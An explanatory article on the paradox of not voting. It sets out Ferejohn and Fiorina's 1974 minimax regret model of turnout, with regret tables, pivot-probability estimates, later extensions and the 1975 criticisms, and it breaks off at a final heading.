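# Ferejohn and Fiorina's Minimax Regret Voter and the Paradox of Not Voting

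## Why voting looked irrational before 1974

The paradox of not voting is that millions of people vote in mass elections even though, according to the theory, voting takes more time and effort than it is worth to a self-interested citizen. To resolve it, Ferejohn and Fiorina (1974) argued in *The Paradox of Not Voting* that a rational citizen need not weigh the possible results by their probabilities. She can instead choose the act whose largest possible regret is smallest, and a citizen who chooses that way will usually vote.

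They wanted to replace a calculation that economists and political scientists had built up over the previous seventeen years.

### The calculus of voting

Expected utility is the standard measure of what an act is worth when its outcome is uncertain. The chooser assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome, multiplies it by the probability of that outcome, and adds up the products. An expected utility maximizer chooses the act with the highest total. For someone who values every dollar equally, a lottery ticket with a one in a thousand chance of winning $500 is worth 50 cents, so they should not pay a dollar for it.

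The economist Anthony Downs applied this reasoning to elections in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). A citizen gains something if the party she prefers governs, and Downs called that gain her party differential. Her vote is worth much less to her than the differential, because the same party will probably win whatever she does. She has to discount the differential by the chance that her own ballot decides the result, and Downs thought the remainder "nearly infinitesimal" in most circumstances. Dowding (2005), in *Is it Rational to Vote?*, points out that Downs cared more about ignorance than about abstention: if a vote is worth so little, so is the information needed to cast it well. The formula that later writers argued over owes more to Gordon Tullock (1967) and to William Riker and Peter Ordeshook (1968). In it, a citizen votes if

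PB > C.

P is the probability that a citizen's vote decides the election. Tullock wrote D for this probability, but D soon came to mean something else. B is the benefit to her of having her favourite in office instead of the opponent, and C is the cost of voting, mostly time and trouble. With two candidates, a vote for the opponent can never help her, so she is choosing between voting for her favourite and staying at home.

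Owen and Grofman (1984) explain in *To vote or not to vote* that a single vote can matter by breaking a tie, which is possible only when the number of other voters is even, or by making one, which is possible only when it is odd. If a coin toss settles ties, breaking a tie raises the chance that the voter's favourite wins from one half to one, and making a tie raises it from zero to one half. Either way, the vote is worth half of B. If the pivot probability P is the chance that one more vote for the favourite would make or break a tie, the condition for voting becomes PB/2 > C.

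If voting costs a citizen $10 and the pivot probability is 1 in 10 million, B must exceed 2 × $10 × 10,000,000, or $200 million, for voting to be worthwhile. Hardly anyone stands to gain that much personally from a change of president. In *The Contradictions of Rational Abstention*, Hovi (1987) used numbers more favorable to voting, a benefit of $10,000 and a cost of $1. Even without halving the expected gain for ties, the cost was a thousand times larger than the gain. If everyone calculated like this, turnout would be close to zero, but Hovi notes that more than half the electorate votes in most elections.

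### How small is the pivot probability?

Tullock put the chance of casting a decisive vote in an American presidential election at less than 1 in 10 million. Riker and Ordeshook used 1 in 100 million. In their derivation, a vote is decisive only if it breaks a tie, not if it creates one.

Theorists then tried to derive the chance of breaking a tie from a model in which every voter independently flips the same weighted coin. With 100 million voters and a perfectly fair coin, Owen and Grofman's formula gives a chance of about 0.00008, or 1 in 12,500. If each voter supports one of the candidates with probability 0.499 instead of 0.5, the chance drops to about 10⁻⁹⁰, according to a calculation by Alan Carling that Dowding reports. It drops so far because 100 million independent flips average out almost completely. The standard deviation of the vote share is 0.005 percentage points, so an expected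 split of 50.1 to 49.9 puts a tie twenty standard deviations away. Using the model requires knowing the exact weight of the coin, which nobody knows before an election.

Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, instead estimated the chance of an exact tie from election forecasts, allowing for realistic forecast errors. That chance is roughly the forecast's probability density at a 50 per cent vote share, divided by the number of voters. For the 1992 national popular vote, their forecast had a mean of 51.5 per cent and a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points. The density at 50 per cent is about 6.9, and dividing by 92 million expected voters gives a 1 in 13.3 million chance of a tie.

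Americans choose presidents through the electoral college, in which the winner of each state normally takes all its electoral votes. A citizen's vote can therefore change the result only if her state would otherwise be tied or one vote away from a tie, and the state's electoral votes then decide the national election. Gelman and colleagues multiplied the two probabilities and got about 1 in 10 million for close elections such as 1992. The chance was higher in Vermont, at 1 in 3.5 million, and lower in lopsided states such as Utah. In the landslides of 1964, 1972 and 1984, it fell to 1 in hundreds of millions everywhere. These estimates count making or breaking a tie as deciding the state, so the halving in the $10 example still applies to them.

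Later estimates are of the same order. A week before the 2008 election, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, put the chance of determining the national outcome at about 1 in 10 million in the four most favourable states and 1 in 60 million for the average voter. For 2024, Eric Neyman, in *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election*, estimated 1 in 3 million for a vote in Pennsylvania, and about 1 in a million when he redid the estimate a week before polling day. Neyman's figure is the rise in the candidate's chance of winning, so it should not be halved. Even at 1 in a million, if voting costs $10, a voter would have to gain more than $10 million personally from their candidate's victory to justify it.

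The chance of a tie also has a lower bound, at least where a simple majority decides. Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, reports a short proof by the philosopher Toby Ord, which assumes only that the forecast of the vote share has a single peak. If the peak lies on the leader's side of 50 per cent, the density never falls between zero and 50, so at 50 it is at least as high as its average over that half of the range, where the underdog wins. That average is twice the underdog's chance of winning. The chance of a tie is therefore at least 2u/n, where u is the underdog's chance and n is the number of voters. With 100 million voters and an underdog who has one chance in ten, the bound is 1 in 500 million, which is tiny but far larger than 10⁻⁹⁰. The bound guarantees little for a presidential voter in California, where the underdog's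 chance of carrying the state is minute.

One objection to this argument is that if everyone stays at home, a single vote decides the election. Owen and Grofman calculated the level of turnout at which P is just large enough to make voting worth its cost, so that nobody gains by switching. Using the coin-flip model, with a cost one thousandth of the benefit, they found that about 640,000 people would vote if the electorate were evenly split, and around 10,000 if it were split 51 to 49. The model therefore predicts some turnout, but far less than in any national election.

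### Enlarging the benefit, or adding a duty

One way to keep expected utility theory is to broaden B, the benefit to the voter if her favourite wins. Tullock divided B into the voter's own gains and the satisfaction she takes in other people's gains, which can be enormous for a sufficiently public-spirited voter. P, the probability that her vote is decisive, shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of voters, while the total benefit grows in proportion to the number of citizens, so the two effects cancel. Ord, in a message that Gelman quotes, concludes that voting does more good than harm, roughly, when the favourite's victory is worth more to the average citizen than the cost of voting is to the voter. The $200 million in the earlier example comes to about 60 cents for each of some 330 million Americans. This seems a good answer for a citizen deciding whether to vote. As an explanation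 of turnout, however, it drops the assumption that voters are self-interested, and Hovi objects that it needs a theory of when people act for others and when for themselves.

Riker and Ordeshook took the other route and added a term. Geys (2006), in *‘Rational’ Theories of Voter Turnout*, writes their version as

R = PB − C + D,

where R is the net reward from voting and D is the satisfaction a citizen gets from the act itself, whatever the result. She may feel that she has done her civic duty, or enjoy declaring for her side. She votes if R is positive, that is, if PB + D > C. Downs had already suggested something similar, that people vote partly to keep democracy going, though one ballot does about as little for the survival of democracy as for the choice of a president.

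The new term, D, made the formula compatible with high turnout, and survey evidence did connect a sense of duty with voting. Many theorists still disliked it because D had to supply almost all of the reason to vote. If a citizen has a benefit of $10,000, a cost of $10 and a pivot probability of 1 in 10 million, PB is worth a twentieth of a cent after halving for ties, and D has to supply the remaining $9.9995. Brian Barry argued in *Sociologists, Economists and Democracy* (1970) that once duty accounts for the vote, the economic model explains nothing more. In Hovi's summary, Barry also objected that appealing to duty doesn't explain why some people have this motive and others lack it. Geys adds that theorists who can insert a suitable satisfaction after the event can explain any behaviour, so their theory predicts nothing.

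This complaint does not apply to every explanation that rests on a private satisfaction. Hunger explains why people enter restaurants, and it can be checked independently of whether they eat. It also rises and falls in ways that physiologists understand. A duty term inferred from the fact that people vote has neither advantage. A theorist could measure duty separately, in surveys, but most of the theory's success would then depend on a variable that economics does little to explain.

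### Risk, uncertainty and regret

Ferejohn and Fiorina kept the payoffs but questioned the rule for combining them. They distinguished risk, where the chooser knows the probabilities, as a roulette player does, from uncertainty, where she knows the possible outcomes but has no probabilities for them. A voter can list the relevant states of the world, which are the ways the other citizens' votes could fall. Her favourite might, for example, win comfortably, lose by one vote or tie. Ferejohn and Fiorina held that she does not know how likely each state is and, if so, she cannot compute PB.

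Many decision theorists reject the distinction. To a subjectivist, a probability is a person's degree of belief, which she can discover by asking herself at what odds she would bet. On that view no probability is strictly unknown, although some rest on better evidence than others. Ferejohn and Fiorina's only reply, in a footnote, was that the distinction still made "some intuitive sense", which is a thin defence. A citizen in 1974 had no good forecast from which to calculate P, and the published guesses differed by a factor of ten or more, but she could still be quite sure that P was not 1 in 100.

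Theorists had devised several rules for choosing under uncertainty without using probabilities. Under maximin, the most cautious of these, a person chooses the act whose worst possible payoff is highest. Under minimax regret, a person chooses the act whose largest possible regret is smallest. An act's regret in a given state of the world is the payoff of the best available act minus the payoff of the act chosen, whether or not the person feels any regret. *Is Minimax Regret Applicable to Voting Decisions?* (Mayer and Good 1975) credits this rule to the statistician L. J. Savage.

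Someone leaving home must decide whether to take an umbrella. Carrying it is a nuisance that lowers their payoff by 1 unit. Being caught in a shower without it lowers the payoff by 6. In a gale the umbrella is useless, and getting soaked lowers the payoff by 10 with or without it. The table gives the payoffs, with regrets in brackets.

| | Dry | Shower | Gale | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
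| Take it | −1 (1) | −1 (0) | −11 (1) | −11 | 1 |
| Leave it | 0 (0) | −6 (5) | −10 (0) | −10 | 5 |

Someone who follows maximin looks only at the gale, where the umbrella makes a bad outcome slightly worse, so she leaves it at home. Someone who follows minimax regret compares the two acts in each state. Taking the umbrella is never worse than leaving it by more than 1, while leaving it can be worse by 5, so she takes it. An expected utility maximizer needs to know the chance of a shower and takes the umbrella if that chance is above one in six. If showers came once in a century, the expected utility maximizer would leave the umbrella at home, but the minimax regret chooser would still take it every day.

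## The 1974 model: how a minimax regret voter decides

A citizen deciding whether to vote faces much the same choice as the person deciding about the umbrella. Voting is a small nuisance that would occasionally prevent a much larger loss. Ferejohn and Fiorina drew up the same kind of table for an election, first with two candidates and then with three.

### Two candidates

The citizen can vote for her favourite, vote for the opponent or abstain. A win for her favourite is worth 1 to her and a win for the opponent is worth 0. A coin toss settles ties, so a tie is worth 1/2. The cost of voting, c, is expressed as a fraction of the difference in value to her between the two wins. If she would gain $1,000 from her favourite's victory and voting costs her $10, c is 0.01.

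One ballot can change the margin by only one vote, so five states of the world cover everything the other citizens might do. Her favourite can be ahead by two or more votes, ahead by one, level, behind by one, or behind by two or more, in each case before she votes. Her payoffs are:

| | Ahead by 2 or more | Ahead by 1 | Level | Behind by 1 | Behind by 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for favourite | 1 − c | 1 − c | 1 − c | 1/2 − c | −c |
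| Vote for opponent | 1 − c | 1/2 − c | −c | −c | −c |
| Abstain | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

A vote for the favourite improves the result in only two of the five states, by breaking a tie in one and making a tie in the other. In the remaining three states, the citizen loses c by voting and the result doesn't change.

The regrets are calculated column by column, as in the umbrella example. If c is below 1/2, the best act is to vote for the favourite in the two states where that helps and to abstain in the other three.

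| | Ahead by 2 or more | Ahead by 1 | Level | Behind by 1 | Behind by 2 or more | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for favourite | c | c | 0 | 0 | c | c |
| Vote for opponent | c | 1/2 + c | 1 | 1/2 | c | 1 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 1/2 − c | 1/2 − c | 0 | 1/2 − c |

If she votes for her favourite, the most she can regret is a wasted trip. If she abstains, the most she can regret is having passed up half the value of the election to save the trip. Voting for the opponent is far worse than either, because in a tie she would hand over an election that she could have won. A minimax regret voter therefore votes for her favourite if c is smaller than 1/2 − c, which means if

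c < 1/4.

If voting costs $10, a minimax regret voter votes when the difference between the candidates is worth more than $40 to her. Under expected utility, with a pivot probability of 1 in 10 million, the difference would have to be worth more than $200 million. For the citizen with $1,000 at stake, the largest regret from voting is $10 and the largest regret from abstaining is $490, so she votes.

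An expected utility maximizer votes if PB/2 > C, where P is the pivot probability. With the cost measured as a fraction of the benefit, this condition becomes

P > 2c.

Setting P at 1/2 in this formula gives c < 1/4, the minimax regret condition. In a two-candidate race, then, the minimax regret voter acts exactly like an expected utility maximizer who believes she has an even chance of being pivotal. She doesn't hold that belief or any other about P. As Dowding puts it, the unknown probability simply drops out of the calculation. If the cost and the stakes are the same, she makes the same decision in an electorate of a hundred as in one of a hundred million.

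The 1/4 threshold depends on how electoral law treats ties. Hovi notes that if a tie has a predetermined winner instead of being settled by a coin toss, the benefit has to be only twice the cost, not four times. Suppose the law awards every tie to the opponent. A vote for the favourite then matters only when it breaks a tie, turning certain defeat into certain victory. The largest regret from abstaining rises to 1 − c, and the citizen votes if c is below 1/2. If voting costs $10, the citizen votes when more than $20 is at stake.

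Either way, the requirement is so mild that almost everyone with a preference meets it. Hovi says that if all citizens followed the rule, everyone would vote except those with exceptionally high costs or a physical obstacle. Applied to the whole electorate, the minimax regret model predicts too much turnout, while the expected utility model predicts far too little.

Ferejohn and Fiorina explain in their footnotes that by rational behaviour they mean only purposeful behaviour and that, strictly speaking, they claim an individual behaves "as if" she were using a particular criterion. They did not suppose that citizens draw up regret tables. They use minimax regret descriptively, to predict what people do. Using it prescriptively, to tell people how they should choose, would require a defence of the rule itself, which the derivation doesn't supply. The derivation shows only that someone who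 follows minimax regret and cares even modestly about the result will vote.

### Why the cost must be below one half

The regret table holds only if c is below 1/2. At higher costs, the cost of voting exceeds its benefit even when the vote changes the result, because one vote can add at most 1/2. Abstaining then dominates voting, meaning that its consequences are at least as good in every state of the world and better in at least one. No sensible decision rule would recommend a dominated act, so at these costs using minimax regret instead of another sensible rule makes no difference.

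Ferejohn and Fiorina thought the assumption was harmless for two reasons. First, they were describing average voters, who prefer one of the candidates and face "the typical costs in time and effort". They conceded that the assumption might fail for people with severe physical handicaps or people totally indifferent between the candidates, but did not expect such groups to make up much of the electorate. Second, the assumption does not help their argument, since every condition they derive for voting is stricter than c < 1/2.

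The second reason is logically decisive. A citizen whose c lies between 1/4 and 1/2 satisfies the assumption and still abstains, so the assumption alone doesn't make anyone in the model vote. The first reason is an empirical guess, and it concerns the stakes at least as much as the cost. Because c is a ratio, a healthy citizen who lives next door to the polling station can have a high c if she thinks the two candidates will govern alike. With a $10 cost, the assumption fails for anyone to whom the result is worth $20 or less. Such a citizen need not be totally indifferent, although $20 is a small value to place on the result of a national election.

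### Why a maximin voter stays at home

Minimax regret is often called a cautious rule, but it favours voting, while maximin, another cautious rule, favours abstaining. In the payoff table, the worst payoff for a citizen who votes is −c, when her favourite loses anyway. The worst payoff for one who abstains is 0, when her favourite loses. Since 0 is better than −c, a maximin voter abstains, however small c is and however much is at stake.

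The two rules treat differently the state in which the citizen's preferred candidate is far behind, which corresponds to the gale in the umbrella example. Her vote can't change the result there, so a maximin voter abstains to avoid the cost of voting. A minimax regret voter who votes in that state regrets only the wasted cost, c, so her choice depends on the states in which her vote could have changed the result.

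Since maximin voters never vote, Ferejohn and Fiorina asked whether "the poor and culturally deprived" might be more likely than the rich and educated to follow maximin, which would help explain why turnout differs between classes. They offered no evidence that the poor do choose this way. Hovi adds that extreme optimists also abstain, which undermines the supposed link between pessimism and abstention. An extreme optimist chooses the act whose best possible payoff is highest, and that payoff is 1 for abstaining but only 1 − c for voting. Of these three rules, only minimax regret ever leads anyone to vote, so the model's predictions depend heavily on how many citizens follow it.

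### Three candidates

With a third candidate, the citizen can also vote for her second choice. Suppose the candidate with the most votes wins and a random draw breaks ties. Her first choice is worth 1 to her, her last choice 0, and her second choice k, a number between 0 and 1. Ferejohn and Fiorina listed 19 states of the world for this case, but four kinds are enough to work out what she does. The table gives the regrets, assuming c is small enough that some vote is worth casting whenever a vote can help.

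| State before she votes | Vote for first choice | Vote for second choice | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate is safely ahead | c | c | 0 |
| First and last choices level, second far behind | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 − c |
| All three level | 0 | 1 − k | (2 − k)/3 − c |
| Second and last choices level, first far behind | k/2 | 0 | k/2 − c |

In the third row, all three candidates are tied. If she abstains, each has a one-in-three chance of winning, so her expected payoff is (1 + k)/3. A vote for her first choice would have secured 1 − c, and the difference is (2 − k)/3 − c. In the last row, a vote for her first choice is wasted, while a vote for her second choice would have raised her payoff from k/2 to k, before subtracting c.

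A vote for the first choice never makes the result worse. Its largest regret is either the wasted cost or the missed chance to rescue the second choice, whichever is greater:

max(c, k/2).

Voting for the second choice has a largest regret of at least 1/2, because the first and last choices might turn out to be level. It can be higher, for instance when k is small and the first and second choices are level. Voting for the last choice is worse still, with a possible regret of 1. For abstaining, the largest regret is

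max(1/2, (2 − k)/3) − c.

Since k is below 1 and c is below 1/2, max(c, k/2) is below 1/2. Voting for the first choice therefore always beats voting for the second, so the citizen only has to decide whether to vote. If k is at most 1/2, she votes when c is below (2 − k)/6. If k is above 1/2, she votes when c is below (1 − k)/2.

A citizen with k = 0.2 likes her second choice little better than her last. Her largest regret from voting is the larger of c and 0.1, and her largest regret from abstaining is 0.6 − c. She votes if c is below 0.3, so if voting costs $10, electing her first choice instead of her last must be worth just over $33 to her. This threshold is slightly lower than in a two-candidate race because a vote can accomplish more in a three-way tie than in a two-way one.

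If she likes her second choice nearly as well as her first, with k = 0.8, voting for her first choice has a largest regret of at least 0.4, and abstaining has one of 0.5 − c. She votes only if c is below 0.1, so she needs a gap of more than $100. With k = 0.98, she would need more than $1,000. As the second choice approaches the first in value, the highest cost at which she will vote falls towards zero.

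A citizen with c = 0.2 votes when her first and last choices are the only candidates. If a candidate she likes almost as much as her favourite joins the race, she stays at home, though neither her cost of voting nor her opinion of the other two has changed. The newcomer creates a state in which she would regret having voted for her favourite. Under minimax regret, that is enough to change her decision, even if the newcomer has no realistic chance of winning.

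### Voting for a second choice

Expected utility maximizers may well vote for a second choice. Suppose a citizen's favourite belongs to a minor party, k is 0.8, and the main contest is between her second and last choices. The chance that one more vote would make or break a tie is 1 in 10 million for those two candidates, and 1 in a billion for each of the two possible ties involving her favourite. Voting for her second choice then adds about 0.4 in 10 million to her expected utility, more than sixty times the 0.6 in a billion or so that voting for her favourite adds. Neither gain is large enough to justify an ordinary trip to the polls, but if she is already there out of a sense of duty, she should vote for her second choice.

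A minimax regret voter with the same preferences and a c of 0.01 votes for her favourite, because her largest regret is then 0.4, compared with 0.49 if she abstains and 0.5 if she votes for her second choice. She ignores how likely each tie is, so it makes no difference that a tie between her favourite and her last choice is a hundred times less likely than one between her second and last choices. The 1974 model therefore predicts which candidate people vote for as well as whether they vote, and researchers could check it against evidence of tactical voting.

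The result also holds with more than three candidates. Emery and Wilson, in *Iterated Regret Minimization in Voting Games*, prove a general version for voters who rank any number of candidates without ties. Their model leaves out abstention and the cost of voting, and it breaks ties by a fixed order of candidates instead of a coin toss. When the candidate with the most votes wins, the largest regret from voting for one's favourite is the gap in utility between the second choice and the last. For any other vote, it is the gap between the first choice and the last, which is always larger. The proof also covers systems in which voters rank the candidates and each rank earns a number of points. In these systems, a minimax regret voter gives her favourite the highest score and her last choice the lowest, but minimax regret does not determine how she should order the candidates in between.

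### A voter who can toss a coin

In the 1974 model, a tiny change in the cost of voting or in what is at stake can switch a citizen from certain voting to certain abstention. If voting costs $10, someone with $41 at stake always votes and someone with $39 at stake never does. In 1979 the political scientist Bernard Grofman removed this abrupt switch by allowing the citizen to randomize, choosing the probability that she votes.

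Suppose that, in a two-candidate race, she votes for her favourite with probability q and otherwise abstains. If her vote would make no difference, her regret is c when she votes and 0 when she doesn't, which averages qc. If her vote would make or break a tie, her regret is 0 when she votes and 1/2 − c when she doesn't, which averages (1 − q)(1/2 − c). Raising q increases the first average and lowers the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

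qc = (1 − q)(1/2 − c).

The solution is q = 1 − 2c. The mixture need not include a vote for the opponent, because voting for the opponent never produces less regret than voting for the favourite and sometimes produces much more.

| Cost c | Gap, if voting costs $10 | Without randomizing | Probability of voting with randomizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $1,000 | Votes | 98% |
| 0.1 | $100 | Votes | 80% |
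| 0.25 | $40 | Indifferent | 50% |
| 0.4 | $25 | Abstains | 20% |
| 0.5 | $20 | Abstains | 0% |

In Grofman's model, the probability of voting falls in a straight line from 1 when c is 0 to 0 when c is 1/2, instead of dropping suddenly at 1/4. Predicted turnout is also more realistic. If every citizen had a c of 0.1, the original model would predict that all of them vote, and Grofman's would predict that 80 per cent do. Grofman thought such gradual responses described human choice better than sudden switches, but he allowed that his model might account for only some voters.

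Randomizing doesn't help an expected utility maximizer, because the value of a mixture is an average of the values of the acts in it and can't exceed the value of the best one. It helps a minimax regret voter because different acts have their largest regrets in different states, and mixing them spreads the regret more evenly. At c = 0.25, tossing a fair coin to decide whether to vote halves her largest regret, from 0.25 to 0.125. But this holds only if she averages her regret over the two outcomes of the toss. Once the coin has landed, she has either voted or abstained, and could regret it by the full 0.25.

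The finding about second choices depends on ruling out such mixtures. With three candidates, k = 0.8 and a negligible cost of voting, a citizen who is certain to vote for her first choice has a maximum regret of 0.4, which occurs when her second and last choices are tied. If she votes for her first choice with probability 5/9 and her second with probability 4/9, her average regret in that state falls to 5/9 × 0.4, or about 0.22. When her first and last choices are tied, it is 4/9 × 0.5, also about 0.22, and it is no higher in any other state. A minimax regret voter who can randomize will therefore vote for her second choice nearly half the time.

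## The objections of 1975 and the authors' reply

In September 1975 the *American Political Science Review*, which had published the 1974 article, printed several critical comments on it and a reply. In the reply, *Closeness Counts Only in Horseshoes and Dancing*, Ferejohn and Fiorina (1975) remarked that even a medieval historian had written to them, and that nearly everyone seemed to have a theory of how voters behave. Most of the objections amounted to the complaint that a minimax regret voter ignores how likely the states of the world are, even when she has a fair idea of the probabilities.

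### What a voter knows about her chances

Beck (1975), in *The Paradox of Minimax Regret*, agreed that citizens do not know the pivot probability exactly, but denied that they know nothing about it. He thought complete ignorance was no more realistic than the perfect information that expected utility theorists had assumed. A rational citizen can know that her chance of making a difference is "at most minuscule" without being able to calculate it.

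Lawrence Mayer and the statistician I. J. Good made a similar point in *Is Minimax Regret Applicable to Voting Decisions?* As Geys summarizes their argument, a voter who cannot name an exact probability can still name a reasonable range. She therefore faces "quasi-risk", for which minimax regret is the wrong rule.

A citizen can often decide whether to vote using only a range of probabilities. Say voting costs her $10 and the top of her range is 1 in 12,500, the coin-flip figure that Owen and Grofman give for an evenly split electorate. If she has less than $250,000 at stake, abstaining has the higher expected utility at every point in the range, so she doesn't need to know which point is correct.

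She could also apply minimax regret to the range itself. Let the pivot probability P lie somewhere between a and b. Voting changes her expected payoff by P/2 − c. If P is really a, voting can turn out to be a mistake that costs her c − a/2. If P is really b, abstaining can be a mistake that costs her b/2 − c. The first figure is smaller than the second, and she votes, if

c < (a + b)/4.

An expected utility maximizer would act the same way if she put P at the midpoint of the range. When the range runs from 0 to 1, the condition becomes c < 1/4, as in the 1974 model. The original minimax regret voter therefore behaves like someone who cannot rule out any pivot probability, even a probability of 1. The next table shows what happens when she can rule out the higher values and the range still starts at 0.

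| Highest pivot probability she considers possible | Stake needed if voting costs $10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | $40 |
| 1 in 100 | $4,000 |
| 1 in 12,500 | $500,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | $400 million |

A voter needs very little political knowledge to move from the first row to the second, and the move multiplies the required stake by a hundred. Beck's objection is therefore serious even if voters' ideas about P are extremely vague.

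Hovi offers some support for the other side. He argues that P really is unpredictable in an electorate made up entirely of rational citizens who care only about the result. If they all expect a high turnout, they all stay at home, but if they all foresee that, they all vote. Apart from a few very unlikely cases, such as two camps of exactly equal size, every combination of choices leaves someone who would have done better by choosing differently, so no citizen can work out what the rest will do. (Equilibria exist if citizens randomize, but Hovi dismisses these because calculating them would require knowing everyone else's costs and preferences.)

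Real voters, however, don't have to deduce turnout from first principles, because they have seen millions vote in election after election. Hovi's own imaginary citizen begins by recalling that no past election came close to a tie, which is good evidence about the next one, whatever an ideally rational electorate would do.

### Dying on the way to the polls

Stephen Stephens (1975) was the most scornful critic. In *The Paradox of Not Voting: Comment*, he praised the extraordinary clarity of the 1974 article, then conjectured that lucid papers in formal political theory are so "patently silly" that many never get published, which leaves the field to obscure nonsense. According to the reply, he and Beck also raised an old objection to minimax rules, based on everyday risks such as crossing a street or driving on a freeway.

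Suppose someone wants a newspaper from a shop across the road. If she crosses and a car kills her, her regret is enormous, whereas if she stays, the most she can regret is going without the paper. A minimax regret chooser therefore never crosses the road, however unlikely an accident is.

The same reasoning applies to voting. Li and Majumdar (2008), in *A Psychologically-Based Model of Voter Turnout*, ask why a minimax regret voter would not stay at home, given that she might die in a traffic accident on the way to the polls. The 1974 table has no such state, because its states describe only how the other votes fall, but nothing in the rule justifies leaving the accident out. Dowding cites Robert Goodin and K. W. S. Roberts, who also wrote in the 1975 exchange, for the point that in a large electorate a citizen may well be more likely to die on the way than to cast the deciding vote.

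To see what the extra state does, take a citizen with a c of 0.01 who values her life at 1,000 times the difference between the candidates. Once the accident is on the list, voting could cost her 1,000.01, while abstaining still has a largest regret of 0.49. She stays at home. But she might also die at home, in a gas explosion that she would have escaped by going to vote. If that happens when the other votes are level, staying at home costs her both her life and the election. (This supposes that she cares who wins even if she doesn't live to see it.)

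| States on the list | Largest regret from voting | Largest regret from abstaining | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five vote counts | 0.01 | 0.49 | Votes |
| Also a fatal accident on the way | 1,000.01 | 0.49 | Abstains |
| Also a fatal explosion at home | 1,000.01 | 1,000.49 | Votes |

With both dangers on the list, the two deaths cancel out and the condition for voting is c < 1/4 again. Her decision has changed twice, although she has learned nothing about the election or either danger. An expected utility maximizer would weight each danger by its tiny probability, so adding one more remote state to the list would hardly ever change the decision.

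A defender could say that nobody thinks about gas explosions when deciding whether to vote. Dowding observes that people leaving the house don't consider the risk of dying unless something in particular has raised it. But if voters leave out states of the world because they are improbable, they should also leave out a tie in a national election, so the defender needs a different reason for keeping the tie. Perhaps voters find a tie easy to imagine because campaigners keep telling them that every vote counts, but that is a psychological claim and would need its own evidence.

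### Candidates who cannot win

In *The Paradox of Not Voting for Oneself* (1975), Tullock pointed out that most American states allow write-in votes. He could therefore choose among at least three candidates in any presidential election: the Republican, the Democrat and himself. For 1972 he put his k at about 0.001, meaning that the difference between the two major candidates was trivial to him compared with becoming president.

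The three-candidate formulas support Tullock's objection. His largest regret from writing in his own name is the cost of voting, or 0.0005 if that is greater. His largest regret from abstaining is about two thirds minus the cost, which occurs if the election ends in a three-way tie. He should therefore always vote for himself. Tullock added that everyone else who would like to be president should do the same, even if that meant 30 million candidates. The election would then amount to a lottery. The possible gain might not be worth the effort of writing a name, but people do buy lottery tickets even though the state takes a large cut.

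Suppose an expected utility maximizer with Tullock's preferences is already in the polling booth. He cares a thousand times more about winning himself than about which major candidate wins, so he should write in his own name if his chance of being pivotal for himself is more than a thousandth of his chance of being pivotal between the major candidates. If his chance of being pivotal between them is 1 in 10 million, his chance of being pivotal for himself must exceed 1 in 10 billion. For that to happen, tens of millions of strangers would have to write in "Gordon Tullock" unprompted and leave him level with a major candidate or one vote behind. This is so unlikely that he should vote for whichever major candidate he prefers.

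Write-in votes can also have the opposite effect. Imagine a citizen who does not want to be president, would be equally happy with either of two friends as president, and prefers both to anyone on the ballot. Her k is 1. If she writes in one friend, the other might turn out to have needed her vote. Her regret would then always be greater than the regret she risks by abstaining, and the difference is the cost of voting. She therefore stays at home, however much she cares about the candidates on the ballot.

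The economist Dennis Mueller later gave an example, reported by Geys, of a voter who is indifferent between two parties and so has no reason to vote. If a small, hopeless third party that she detests enters the race, she has to go to the polls in case it wins by a single vote. Dowding mentions the broader implication that extreme candidates should raise turnout even when they have little support.

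The full table of regrets doesn't support the example as it stands. Suppose the two acceptable parties are worth 1 each to the voter and the hated one 0. If she votes for one acceptable party, the other might be tied with the hated party, and she could have broken the tie by voting for it instead. Her largest regret is therefore 1/2 whichever of the two she chooses, but only 1/2 − c if she abstains. Under approval voting, where a voter may support several candidates, she wouldn't have to guess which acceptable party needed her vote. She could back both, her largest regret would fall to c, and Mueller would be right for any c below 1/4.

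The example does work for a voter with a mild preference. Suppose her first choice is worth $25 more to her than her second and $125 more than the hated candidate, and voting costs $10. In the model's units, k is 0.8 and c is 0.08.

| Candidates | Largest regret from voting for first choice | Largest regret from abstaining | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second choices only | 0.08 ($10) | 0.02 ($2.50) | Abstains |
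| Hated candidate added | 0.40 ($50) | 0.42 ($52.50) | Votes |

In the two-way race she would vote only if the difference between the candidates were worth more than $40 to her. Once the hated candidate enters, a difference of more than $20 between her first and second choices is enough, provided that her second choice is closer in value to her first than to her last. Making the hated candidate even worse doesn't lower this threshold. The hated candidate therefore brings out only people for whom the difference between the two main candidates is worth between $20 and $40, not those who are indifferent between them. The implication about extreme candidates applies to fewer voters than Mueller suggested, but for these voters it is just as odd, because the hated candidate may have no support at all.

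### An option she would never choose

A minimax regret voter's decision can also depend on which acts are available. Suppose there are three candidates, with k = 0.9 and c = 0.1, and that at first a citizen may only vote for her favourite or abstain. Her maximum regret from voting is the wasted cost, 0.1. Her maximum regret from abstaining is 0.40, which occurs when her favourite and her last choice are tied, so she votes.

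If the voter can also vote for her second choice, the extra option should make no difference, because Ferejohn and Fiorina showed in 1974 that a minimax regret voter never takes it.

| Act | Largest regret, two options | Largest regret, three options |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for favourite | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Vote for second choice | Not available | 0.50 |
| Abstain | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With three options, including a vote for her second choice, she abstains because of the state in which her second and last choices are tied and her favourite is far behind. When she couldn't vote for her second choice, nothing she did in that state would have helped, so her regret from voting for her favourite was only the cost of voting. Now she could have made her second choice win, so her regret from voting for her favourite also includes that missed opportunity.

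Decision theorists generally want a rule to satisfy a consistency condition under which the best of three acts remains the best when one of the other two is removed. Expected utility maximizers and maximin choosers always satisfy it, because the value they give an act doesn't depend on what else is available. Minimax regret choosers can violate it, because they measure every act against the best one available.

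This is not absurd as a description of feelings, since a person may well blame herself more for a bad result if she had the means to prevent it. But it is hard to defend as advice, because a citizen who is about to vote for her favourite should not go home on learning that she has another option, one she would reject.

### A description of voters instead of advice

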